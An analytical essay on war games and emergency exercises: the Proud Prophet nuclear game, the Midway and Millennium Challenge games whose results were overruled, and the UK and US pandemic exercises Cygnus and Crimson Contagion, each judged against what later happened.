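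The blue team used NATO's 1967 doctrine, which had three stages: direct defence, deliberate escalation and a general nuclear response. Limited nuclear strikes belong to the middle stage. They are supposed to destroy something useful and to signal that NATO is willing to go further but will stop if the other side stops. For this to work, the enemy has to notice that the strike is limited, believe NATO's promise to stop, and prefer a ceasefire to a reply.

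The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied forces then attacked West Germany and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When the attacking forces began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with nuclear weapons of its own to delay NATO's reinforcements, and the front stabilised.

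At this point, according to the theory, Moscow should have accepted a ceasefire. Instead both sides used larger nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Western and Central Europe, and then strategic weapons aimed at military targets, including a Soviet naval base on the Baltic. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations. With Western Europe and Poland in ruins, Weinberger ordered the general nuclear response, and in all half a billion people died in the game.

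War Room concludes that the American participants had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, which goes further than the game can support. Defense Department staff and intelligence analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them, so their refusal to stop can't show what the Soviet leadership would have done. The game does show that the American plan for limited strikes assumed the Soviets would back down, while the government's own Soviet specialists expected them to hit back. Someone could have noticed this by comparing two sets of documents, but a game brings together the people who write war plans and the people who study the enemy, who normally work in different offices.

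Part of the escalation also came from the game's design. The designers wanted to test existing plans, so the American (blue) team worked from a doctrine whose last stage was an all-out nuclear strike. The team took that step after the earlier stages failed. If its instructions had been to end the war on any terms, it might have looked for a way out after the front stabilised.

Proud Prophet has done little to settle the wider argument about limited nuclear war, because it is a single run and its result is compatible with either side's view. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a blog post on the New York Times article, finds the rapid escalation unsurprising, because nuclear weapons leave no room for subtle strategy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American research organisation, complains that reporters, academics and officials list the reasons why a war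 might turn nuclear but omit the reasons for caution, which could bias political leaders' judgement.

### Did the game change American strategy?

Bracken claims the game had a large effect. He says Weinberger and Vessey rejected many strategic concepts because they found them irresponsible or incompatible with what American forces could do. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed.

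The public record gives this only weak support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* recounts that Reagan had declared in April 1982, more than a year before the game, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". By then he had other reasons to think about the subject, since the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* documents his briefing on the nuclear war plan and IVY LEAGUE 82, an exercise that involved a nuclear strike on North America. Weinberger is more likely to have changed his mind, because in March 1982 he signed defence guidance that embraced planning for a protracted nuclear war.

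But the plans are hard to reconcile with Bracken's account. In November 1983, five months after Proud Prophet began, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise to practise releasing nuclear weapons. In the scenario, published by the National Security Archive, a limited nuclear attack failed to stop the enemy, so NATO's commanders asked for further strikes and carried them out on the last morning. NATO may have written that scenario before anyone had absorbed the lessons of Proud Prophet, but it kept its 1967 doctrine until 1991, and the United States still had the option of launching on warning when the Cold War ended.

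Bracken may well be right about what two men thought in the summer of 1983. But he and Karber, the main witnesses to the game's importance, both worked on it. If the Pentagon ever releases the censored findings, they will show what the analysts recommended but not whether anyone adopted it. Elsewhere, Bracken makes the more modest claim that Weinberger learned how unprepared the government was for a crisis because it didn't understand the dynamics. This is easier to believe, but it doesn't imply that any plans changed.

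### Arguments against using nuclear weapons

Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, reported a common criticism of free-form games: nobody can replicate them, and they produce no tangible research results. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, used records from 26 free-form American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972, some against opponents with nuclear weapons and some against opponents without them. The players included senior officials and officers, and many of the records include their explanations, given afterwards, of the decisions they made. Such records are useful because real deliberations about nuclear weapons mostly stay secret, while censors reviewing a game's files care more about technical data on weapons than about what the players said.

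Pauly searched the records for five kinds of argument to learn why players held back from using nuclear weapons. A game can appear in more than one row.

| Argument | What players said, in essence | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | The weapons aren't needed, or conventional ones would work better | 9 |
| Reputation | Our reputation would suffer | 8 |
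| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | It would set a precedent | 1 |

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, points out that deterrence was the only recorded argument against using nuclear weapons in five of the games. In one other game, SIGMA I-64, whose players considered how to save South Vietnam in April 1964, the only recorded objection was the practical one that nuclear weapons would be of little use there.

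This suggests when such players might have been willing to use nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation is weaker against an enemy that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and the practical objection disappears if conventional forces are losing badly. Both conditions depend on the scenario, and Ludvik objects that even Pauly's appendix describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. It describes the first, POLEX I, only as a crisis in Poland. If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO's forces stayed on their own side of the Iron Curtain, no theory is needed to explain why the players didn't use nuclear weapons.

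Ludvik also considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON 72, for example, participants reported that they saw no real role for nuclear weapons in such a limited action, and that nobody would promise the conflict wouldn't escalate. Pauly counted this as deterrence, though it also looks like practicality. With 26 games, a few such changes could reverse the order of practicality and reputation, but ethics and precedent would probably remain far behind.

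DETEX deserves more weight than the other games because its designers can hardly have produced the result themselves. They had tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

The lack of ethical arguments is harder to interpret. Ludvik takes it as evidence against a nuclear taboo, a shared moral inhibition that scholars have proposed to explain why no country has used nuclear weapons since 1945. But officials in a Pentagon meeting may present a moral objection as a practical one because they expect colleagues to take that more seriously. The title of *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* implies roughly this about the players at RAND. Pauly's counts cover only the arguments that players made in front of the group, and the players can no longer be asked about any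 they kept to themselves.

Pauly's comparison between kinds of players has held up better. Undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. Researchers often use students because they are cheap and available, but these records suggest that students are poor substitutes for a cabinet. However, no two groups faced exactly the same situation. Researchers now make cleaner comparisons by running one scenario many times, with both people and language models.

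### Players know that no one will die

Players' decisions in all of these games kill nobody, and it isn't clear whether this makes them more or less likely to escalate than real leaders. If it makes them reckless, real leaders would show at least as much restraint as the players in Pauly's records, and the half-billion deaths in Proud Prophet would look exaggerated. But safety may also make players calmer than they would be in a real crisis, because they don't feel the pressure to fire first that a leader would feel if he believed missiles were about to destroy his forces.

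The Pentagon official John McNaughton had taken part in Schelling's games before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and during it he remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was judging how the deliberations felt, so his remark is some evidence that games reproduce the arguments and confusion of a crisis, but not that a president would give the same order in a game as in a real one.

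Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons get used in scenarios when nobody has used them in war since 1945, and points to the political difficulties of crossing the threshold, which the scenarios tend to leave out. Proud Prophet seems a good example. To fire nuclear shells in West Germany in the game, Weinberger only had to tell his stand-in. In reality, he would have needed the president's order and would have had to face a West German government whose citizens lived there.

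## Two games whose results were overruled: Midway 1942 and Millennium Challenge 2002

Senior officials received the warnings from the SIGMA games but carried on regardless. In two other well-known games, the people in charge changed an unwelcome result during play.

### Midway

In early May 1942, officers of Japan's Combined Fleet rehearsed their next operations in a war game aboard the battleship Yamato. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the fleet's commander, planned to seize Midway, an American atoll in the central Pacific, and destroy the American carriers when they came to defend it. His chief of staff, Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, presided over the game and could overrule the umpires.

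One of these umpires was Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, whose postwar book with the naval aviator Mitsuo Fuchida gives the most detailed account of the game. Bombers based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers while the carriers' own aircraft were away attacking the island. Okumiya rolled the dice, as the rules required, and got nine hits, which sank the carriers Akagi and Kaga. Ugaki cut the nine hits to three, so Kaga still sank but Akagi escaped with light damage. Kaga's sinking was later reversed too, and the carrier took part in the next stage of the game, an advance on New Caledonia and Fiji.

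The real battle took place a month later, and the U.S. Pacific Fleet's report on it lists both ships among four Japanese carriers sunk. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey counts nine hits in the attack that crippled three of them, which is, by coincidence, the number Okumiya's dice had given.

The story has since become a standard warning against rigged games, but its details change between retellings. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the umpires cancel the sinkings because they don't want to offend their superiors. In the Navy League's version, the officer playing the American side does what Nimitz later did, until an umpire rules it "impossible". In Okumiya's version, however, the umpire reports the losses and his superior reduces them.

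Other historians consider Ugaki's ruling ordinary umpiring. Presiding officers often overruled the dice, and nine hits was a lot for land-based bombers attacking moving ships. In the real battle, such bombers attacked the carriers repeatedly and didn't hit any, so Ugaki's ruling on the hits was closer to the real outcome than the dice roll was. Bringing Kaga back is also defensible, because the staff needed carriers to rehearse the next operation.

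Ugaki also saw the main danger. According to the same book, he asked what the carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank during the attack on Midway. The carriers' staff gave a vague answer, and Yamamoto wanted half the aircraft kept ready to attack ships. On 4 June, the carriers' commander had already ordered that reserve rearmed for a second attack on the island when he learned that American ships were nearby. The right question had therefore come up in the game, but nobody insisted on a proper answer. This failure was more serious than the six missing hits, though the evidence for it comes from two officers writing after a defeat, and historians have since refuted other parts of their book.

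### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sixty years later, the US armed forces tested "rapid decisive operations", a theory that better information would let them win in weeks a war that used to take months. An important part was "operational net assessment", a database of intelligence on an enemy's forces, politics and economy that commanders were supposed to use to predict the effects of their actions.

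Congress ordered the test, which the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes as the largest joint experiment the country had ever conducted. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) draws on that report and on interviews with most of the senior officials involved. Preparations took two years, and the whole experiment cost $250 million. From 24 July to 15 August 2002, some 13,500 people took part at 17 computer simulation sites and nine sites with real troops and equipment.

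The game was set in 2007. A blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell confronted a country resembling Iraq or Iran, where a rogue general controlled the south. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the rogue general and led a red team of 90. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked Van Riper as a "devious sort of guy".

Van Riper already distrusted the command's games. In a game the year before, the control team had told him that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although their commander had never known where the missiles were. This time Kernan said publicly that there would be "free play" and that the red team could win.

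#### Ten minutes in the Gulf

Blue sent an ultimatum with a deadline of 27 July. Van Riper knew his side could not accept it, and the real American government had recently declared a policy of pre-emptive attack, so he decided to strike first. He expected the Americans to intercept his radio and telephone traffic, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signalled to pilots with lights.

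Van Riper wrote in his after-action report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), that he rehearsed the attack on 26 July with about two-thirds of his aircraft and saw no reaction. Blue's intelligence staff had noted in a summary dated 15 July that red pilots seemed to be training for a simultaneous missile strike on an important American ship.

The attack came from launchers on land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. It sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in five to ten minutes. Gary Luck, the retired general who led the control team, called Kernan and said, "Sir, Van Riper just slimed all of the ships." Kernan told him to refloat them. The final ruling was that Blue had lost four ships, none of them a major warship or a landing ship.

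The 19 sinkings are doubtful evidence of how a real fleet would fare. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing transcript, Kernan explained that the real ships in the landing exercise had to stay in training lanes near the coast. The computer moved the simulated fleet there too, within sight of the enemy, although the navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the simulated ships' defences because they had started firing at civilian traffic.

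In his report, Van Riper acknowledges a narrower fault, that Blue's missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. A retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles and found that only one more ship, the cruiser Antietam, would have survived. The recalculation is a useful check, but it doesn't correct for the fleet's position or for the defences that Kernan says were off.

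The failure to see the attack coming is much better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how well a simulated ship defends itself. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, told the same briefing that operational net assessment was supposed to "see all, know all" and that "obviously, it failed". Bell had sensed the attack coming, but his staff, who were using the new tool, had not.

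#### What the control team changed

Van Riper's report and the messages it reproduces make it possible to list the main interventions.

| When | Result or plan | What the control team did | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first strike | Blue loses most of its fleet | Reduced the loss to four ships | Blue needed ships to continue |
| 28–29 July | Red wants to fight at night | Barred Red's ground forces from starting combat at night, but not Blue's | Too few staff on the night shift |
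| 29 July | Red's air defences threaten the landing | Had Red switch on its radars so that Blue could destroy them, and planned to turn off any that survived | The real landing had a fixed date |
| 29 July | Red plans to use nerve gas against an invasion | Forbade it | Out of character for the red general |
| 5 August | Blue is too weak to take four islands | Scripted a surrender on two | Blue could concentrate on the other two |
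| 5–9 August | Blue can't find the red general | Scripted his location each day until Blue killed him | The scenario was to end with a raid on him |

From 29 July, the exercise director gave orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper gave up his command six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser. His report, finished on 12 August, concluded that the result had been "preordained" since at least 31 July and that the whole event could only count as training. He objected mainly that the command could not assess its theory against an enemy it had stopped from thinking. An e-mail he had written to colleagues to complain soon leaked. On 16 August the Army Times published Sean Naylor's article about it, which Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reproduces in part.

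#### The organisers' reply

Kernan's best argument was about the schedule. Paratroopers, marines and crews were waiting at bases across the United States, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area, a real force would have waited for the chemicals to disperse, but the exercise could not wait. General Peter Pace, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the refloating on similar grounds. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) quotes him as saying that a player who dies on the first day can sit idle for the next 13 days or come back to life and provide 13 more days of experiment.

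Pace was right about the ships, because stopping the experiment would have wasted the troops' time and left most of its questions unanswered. Van Riper was also not a neutral witness, since he already thought the theory was dangerous and set out to show its faults. According to Kernan, Van Riper didn't know all the limits on the live forces.

But the schedule can't explain everything in the table. The live landing didn't require anyone to reveal the red general's location in August. Officials also gave different reasons for banning chemical weapons. On 29 July the exercise director said they didn't suit the general's character, on 1 August the control team cited secrecy rules, and in September Kernan cited the aircraft. Kernan's reason is the most convincing, but it wouldn't justify a ban after the landing.

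The command's 752-page final report became public only about a decade later. In it, the command conceded that the control team had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this "ensured a blue team operational victory". The command also described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful", according to Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. Jones requested Van Riper's own report in 2013, and the Pentagon released a censored copy in 2024.

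### How a failure can drop out of a report

In both games, the people responsible for the plan also controlled the rules. Ugaki was chief of staff to the admiral whose plan he was testing. Cash told reporters that his directorate had developed both the concepts and the experiment. He also said that he worked hard to make concepts fail so that he could repair them, and he may well have meant it. A sponsor can overrule a defeat without being dishonest, because an unexpected defeat can always be the model's fault, and someone who believes in the plan will suspect the model first.

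Models also make errors in the plan's favour, and these are less likely to be noticed. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 67 more anti-missile interceptors than the navy would have owned in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. The control team did not correct this. If a model errs equally often in both directions and the control team corrects only the errors that hurt the sponsor, the plan will look better than it is, even if every correction is right.

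Restarting a game is legitimate if the report describes both the defeat under one set of conditions and the victory under another. But a summary usually describes how a game ended, and Millennium Challenge ended with a Blue victory. Zenko recounts that officials responded to the leak by insisting that the game had validated every major concept.

The defeat was not entirely ignored, however. At the September briefing, Kernan said that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward, and operational net assessment wasn't one of them. This counts against Van Riper's view that the whole exercise was a sham, although Kernan was speaking a month after the leak and might have said something different without it. Bell, the defeated commander, had seen the first result himself, unlike readers of the summary. He took the lesson seriously and later set up at least 20 red teams in his own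 commands.

### Safeguards

Rules fixed in advance would have prevented much of the quarrel. The organisers knew the limits on the aircraft and could have written down before play that Red must not contaminate the landing area. They would then have had to admit that the game could not test a landing under chemical attack. Nobody writing the rules would have foreseen that the computer would move the fleet towards the shore, so a control team needs some power to intervene.

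For those cases it should log every override, with the original result, the new result, the reason, who ordered it and which side gained. The table above is a rough version of such a log, but it relies on the account of the commander whom the overrides hurt. An official log would be harder to dismiss. There seems to have been no log at Midway, and we know of the nine hits only because an umpire survived the war and wrote about them.

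An independent control team would not take orders from the plan's owner. Luck had the authority to ensure fair play, but when the simulated fleet sank, he called Kernan, who decided what to do. Okumiya, a lieutenant commander, could hardly contradict a rear admiral. The sponsor can keep the right to stop the game or to pay for another run, as long as someone else decides what each move achieves. Even outsiders may go easy on a sponsor who might hire them again, so independence works best with a log that others can read.

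Finally, the sponsor should publish the first result along with any objections to it. For Millennium Challenge, that would mean reporting the loss of 19 ships, the objections that the fleet was too close to shore and had its defences off, and the reasons for the restart. The armed forces have a fair reason for secrecy, since such a report may show an enemy how to sink a carrier. But they could send it to someone who isn't responsible for the plan, such as the members of Congress who had ordered the experiment. After the 2001 game, Joint Forces Command had told Congress that the game corroborated its concepts, a claim Van Riper considered untrue.

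Sponsors have a selfish reason to accept these limits. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015) reports that teachers have long used Millennium Challenge as an example of how not to run a war game, and that Joint Forces Command never recovered its credibility. Anderson was on the red team.

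## Pandemic exercises and the test that COVID-19 gave them

Health ministries also hold war games, which they call exercises, with a disease in place of the enemy. The control team decides in advance how the disease spreads, and the players find out whether their plans, staff and powers are enough to deal with it. The United Kingdom held a large exercise of this kind, Cygnus, in October 2016, and the United States held another, Crimson Contagion, in August 2019. COVID-19 then put the same institutions, and mostly the same plans, under real strain.

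Nobody in charge overruled the results of the two pandemic exercises, unlike those of the Midway and Millennium Challenge war games. The officials who ran the exercises wrote down in detail what had gone wrong, so each finding can be checked against what happened in 2020.

### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had delayed it. More than 950 people took part, according to *Annex B* (2020), the official report by Public Health England, which ran the exercise. They came from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the National Health Service (NHS), the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, six prisons and eight local resilience forums. These forums are partnerships in which an area's councils, police and health services plan for emergencies.

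The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. Up to half the population would catch the disease, and between 200,000 and 400,000 more people than usual would die. The government had ordered a vaccine, but none had arrived. Players worked from their usual offices, phoned and e-mailed each other, and prepared for four meetings of COBR, the committee that manages national emergencies. Ministers chaired two of the meetings.

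The exercise mainly tested the 2011 national influenza strategy. Players had to read it alongside at least eight other documents, and some of the organisations it mentioned no longer existed. Some teams had no written plan and relied on colleagues who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Others wrote plans in the months before the exercise but had not trained anyone to use them.

Care homes are the clearest example of how the plans failed. The NHS expected its hospitals to fill up within days, so it proposed moving patients into care homes. Local officials doubted that the homes could take them but couldn't check, because private companies ran much of the sector and nobody had a full count of places. It was also unclear whether the health department or the department for local government should collect the figures.

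National officials had just as much trouble finding out what was going on. The eight forums' reports ranged from "under control" to "near catastrophic", and the department that received them couldn't combine them into one picture. Local teams planned from at least three sets of figures, all derived from the same data. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments felt left out of important decisions, such as the release of an antiviral drug from the stockpile.

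Messages to the public were also poor. In the exercise, the NHS cancelled planned surgery while Public Health England repeated its standard advice. One official message assured people that the country was "well prepared for Swan Flu", the fictional disease. Members of a focus group who read articles based on these messages thought some people might suspect a cover-up.

Public Health England considered the command structure sound but concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". It listed 22 lessons, including that the government should write a single overall plan showing who does what, prepare emergency legislation, study how the public would react, and find ways to expand hospital care, social care and mortuaries quickly.

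The mortuaries overflowed because of the number of deaths the designers had chosen. But the exercise did show that local services had no joint plan for dealing with this, and that finding would have held with far fewer deaths.

### What became of the 22 lessons

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) traces what the government did next. It was the first report from the public inquiry into the UK's handling of COVID-19, chaired by Heather Hallett, a retired judge.

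In February 2017, a committee of ministers discussed pandemic influenza and asked for a programme of work. A Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, led jointly by the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health, began in March. By August, the head of the government's emergency planning staff was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources. The board had promised to finish the work by early 2018, but in April of that year ministers wrote that there was more to do and extended the deadline by a year.

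The board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019, because its staff were needed for Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. The committee of ministers above it did not meet again after February 2017. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry he had found it reassuring that a structure with resources was dealing with the matter.

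In June 2020, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete, though officials considered six of those partly addressed. The virus had reached the UK about five months earlier, in January, and almost certainly no more than eight lessons had been completed by then. Scotland kept its own list and had 8 of the 22 outstanding when the pandemic began.

The UK Government's *Annex A*, a public note on the exercise, states that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on all of them "have been taken forward". This doesn't contradict the count, because officials can take an action forward for years without finishing it, but a reader would think that the work was done.

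Before COVID-19, UK officials had drafted an emergency bill, which helped Parliament pass the Coronavirus Act within days in March 2020, and had made progress on handling large numbers of deaths. They had not finished their plans for expanding health and social care or their revision of the 2011 pandemic strategy.

Two former ministers defended Yellowhammer before the inquiry. Oliver Dowden said it had made the country "match fit", since the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff who could move to pandemic work, and Michael Gove agreed. Yellowhammer also left officials with larger stocks of medicines and a better understanding of supply chains. These benefits helped once the pandemic had started. The board had missed its first deadline before Yellowhammer took its staff, and Hallett concludes that it would have been late even without Yellowhammer.

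### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of events on pandemic influenza in 2019, ending with an exercise from 13 to 16 August. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists 12 states, 74 local or regional health bodies, 15 Native American nations, 19 federal bodies, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations as participants. The White House National Security Council also took part.

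In the scenario, tourists catch a new strain of bird flu in China and carry it home by plane. The first American case appears in Chicago, and the exercise begins 47 days later. The vaccine in the national stockpile doesn't match the strain, although it can serve as a first dose. Forecasters expect 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die.

HHS wanted to know what happens when it leads the response instead of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which normally handles disasters. After a hurricane, the president can make a declaration under the Stafford Act, the main law on disaster relief. FEMA can then draw on a relief fund, assign tasks to other agencies and pay them for the work. HHS had no such fund and no power to assign tasks. It could ask other agencies for help under a 1932 law, but it would have to reimburse them with money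 it didn't have.

The rules also conflicted. A 2003 presidential directive put the secretary of homeland security, whose department includes FEMA, in charge of domestic emergencies, while one from 2016 let another department lead. Some officials therefore thought HHS was in charge of everything, while others thought it led on medicine and FEMA led on the rest. The players mostly followed the second reading. HHS sent the White House a briefing for senior leaders on the first day, and FEMA sent its own on the second, with partly different information. The two agencies' computer systems could not exchange data, so staff copied requests and answers between them by hand.

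The states did not know which office to ask for supplies or why their requests were refused. Officials in New England asked how to ration care when hospitals were full and had received no answer by the time the exercise ended. Colorado asked whether it could spend an existing federal grant on the emergency and received no guidance.

HHS found that the United States could not make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines for a severe pandemic, and could not rely on imports because every other country would be buying too. Vaccine production alone would cost $6.2 billion, and Congress could take two months to provide emergency money. HHS recommended a standing fund of $10 billion, a clear legal basis for HHS to lead, and more domestic manufacturing.

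The official in charge signed the report on 9 December 2019. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cluster of unexplained pneumonia later that month, and the United States confirmed its first case six weeks after the signing. HuffPost, citing a New York Times investigation, reported that the Trump administration had taken little action on many of the lessons. This is true but somewhat unfair, because six weeks is too short to build a mask factory or pass a law.

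The better criticism is that some of the problems, such as confusion about the Stafford Act, had already come up in earlier events of the series. Many of the recommendations are only that an agency "consider" something, with no deadline. HHS told recipients to keep the report in a locked container and share it only with people who needed to know, so the public did not see it until September 2020, when someone obtained it under the Freedom of Information Act.

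### The findings against 2020

| Finding in the exercise | What happened in 2020 | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|
| US: HHS and FEMA don't know who leads | HHS led at first; the vice-president took over coordination in February, and FEMA took over operations in March | Yes |
| US: too few masks and other supplies, and too little domestic production | Hospitals reused masks, and states bid against each other for equipment | Yes |
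| US: states don't know how to get federal help | Governors disputed with Washington who should obtain supplies | Yes |
| US: no money ready for the response | Congress provided $8.3 billion in early March | Partly |
| UK: nobody knows if care homes can take hospital patients | Hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, many without a test | Yes, with an added danger |
| UK: the other three governments feel left out of decisions | In May, England dropped the "stay at home" message and the other three nations kept it | Yes |
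| UK: soldiers may have to guard pharmacies | Most people obeyed the lockdown | No |

The American findings on law and money held up less well than those on supplies. HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act unlikely, but President Trump made one on 13 March 2020, and within a month he had also approved a major disaster declaration for every state. Congress approved the first emergency money less than two weeks after the White House asked for it, though about eight weeks after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. Officials in an exercise can read the law correctly and still misjudge how a president will use it. The supply findings were less exposed to this error, because a presidential decision could not produce masks that nobody had made.

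In the UK, Exercise Cygnus correctly identified care homes as a weak point but missed the main danger. Local officials in the exercise worried about whether the homes had room for patients, but patients arriving in 2020 could also bring the virus with them. People still dispute how many outbreaks began that way. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *News* (2026) summarises the Inquiry's third report as finding that healthcare systems "came close to collapse" but coped, "only just". This fits the warning from Cygnus about a lack of spare capacity, although the players in Cygnus faced a worse disease.

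Protective equipment was a problem in the UK too. It had come up repeatedly in earlier exercises and in the preparations for Cygnus. The health department's most senior official told the inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out, but that staff in some places had to use the wrong kind.

Some of these matches are weaker evidence than they look. Almost any large emergency will show that agencies are unsure of their roles, so finding this in an exercise predicts very little. The care home finding is stronger evidence because it concerned a specific plan and a specific reason it might fail. Findings also carry more weight when they recur. In 2003, after the first outbreak of SARS (a severe disease caused by a related coronavirus), the concerns identified in a British exercise called Shipshape already included contact tracing, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and a strategy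 for care homes. If different scenarios keep exposing the same weaknesses, the designers' choice of scenario is unlikely to be the cause.

### What the exercises left out

No British exercise before 2020 rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown. The 2011 strategy assumed that the country could not stop pandemic influenza from spreading, so officials planned to treat the sick with stockpiled antiviral drugs until a vaccine arrived. They had no antiviral drug or vaccine for COVID-19. Public Health England had designed its testing and tracing for a few hundred cases, so the government had to build a national system from scratch during the pandemic.

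Hallett concludes that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic". But the choice of influenza is only part of the explanation, because British officials had also held an exercise on a coronavirus. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario started with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its own outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and debated whether to isolate people in hotels or ask them to stay at home.

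Exercise Alice produced 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions but never did. Officials partly completed some, but nobody wrote the paper on South Korea or planned for quarantine. According to Hallett, nobody in the department or at Public Health England considered Alice and Cygnus together and asked how to slow a new disease that could cause a pandemic.

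The starting point of the scenarios also mattered. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion began at almost the same point, in week seven and on day 47. By then the disease was widespread, and the players could only manage the damage. South Korea and Taiwan were most effective against COVID-19 in the first weeks, when they tested quickly, traced contacts and isolated people who might be infectious. An influenza exercise that started with the first case would at least have made the players decide whether to try to contain the disease.

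Ministers even asked for something close to a lockdown plan. At the February 2017 meeting, they agreed that the government should examine pandemics with different characteristics, look at more radical ways to control transmission, and consider whether people outside essential services should stay at home. The board's work plan included none of these. Crimson Contagion also assumed influenza, but its players closed schools, worked from home and found they had too few laptops. Assuming influenza therefore made such measures easy to overlook, but it didn't prevent planners from considering them.

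Three American exercises held outside government were built around different threats. In Dark Winter, held by the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre and its partners in June 2001, a former senator played the president during a smallpox attack. The exercise tested how leaders would ration about 12 million doses of vaccine and divide powers with the states. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, which critics considered far too high, and this assumption largely determined how fast the disaster unfolded. In Clade X (May 2018), players acting as the National Security Council faced an engineered virus with no vaccine and had to decide on travel bans, quarantine and who should get scarce care. Event 201, held in New York in October 2019, tested whether governments and companies could cooperate on supplies, trade and false information.

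The disease in Event 201 was a new coronavirus, and the real one appeared about ten weeks later. SARS and MERS are enough to explain the choice, since they had made a coronavirus an obvious candidate. The World Health Organization had put both on its list of research priorities in 2017, and in 2018 it added "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease nobody had yet seen. Conspiracy theorists nevertheless took the coincidence as proof that the organisers had known. Event 201 was a discussion among prominent people that lasted less than four hours. Health ministry staff did not work through the plans they would have to use, so the exercise could not have revealed the missing count of care home places.

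### The inquiry's criticism of the exercises

Hallett objects to how British officials ran their exercises as well as to the choice of disease. In her view, exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another body had gone to court, and didn't learn of Alice until 2022. Two experts on health inequality reviewed material from 12 exercises and found no mention of the particular needs of vulnerable people.

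Some of this is easier to see in hindsight. An exercise can't cover every disease, and Hallett accepts that designers have to choose some risks over others. Secrecy can also be defended, because a report predicting overflowing mortuaries could frighten people. But councils and care homes would have had to carry out much of the plan, and they couldn't prepare for problems nobody had told them about.

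The comparison with East Asia also needs care. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, told the inquiry the UK might have avoided its first lockdown if it had learned from other countries. But South Korea and Taiwan had learned mainly from real epidemics, which had killed people and embarrassed governments, and an exercise puts much less pressure on a finance ministry. Real experience can also mislead. The 2009 swine flu was so mild in the UK that it left officials overconfident.

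### Responsibility for repairs

Cygnus therefore revealed real weaknesses in British institutions, although its planners wrongly expected the next pandemic to be influenza. Care homes need staff and protective equipment in any pandemic, so finishing the work on social care would have helped against COVID-19. But completing all 22 lessons would not have given the UK a national testing system, because the lessons did not include one. Carrying out the actions from Alice would have been a start towards one. Hallett believes that the country would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on all its past exercises, which is plausible, though nobody can say how many lives this would have saved.

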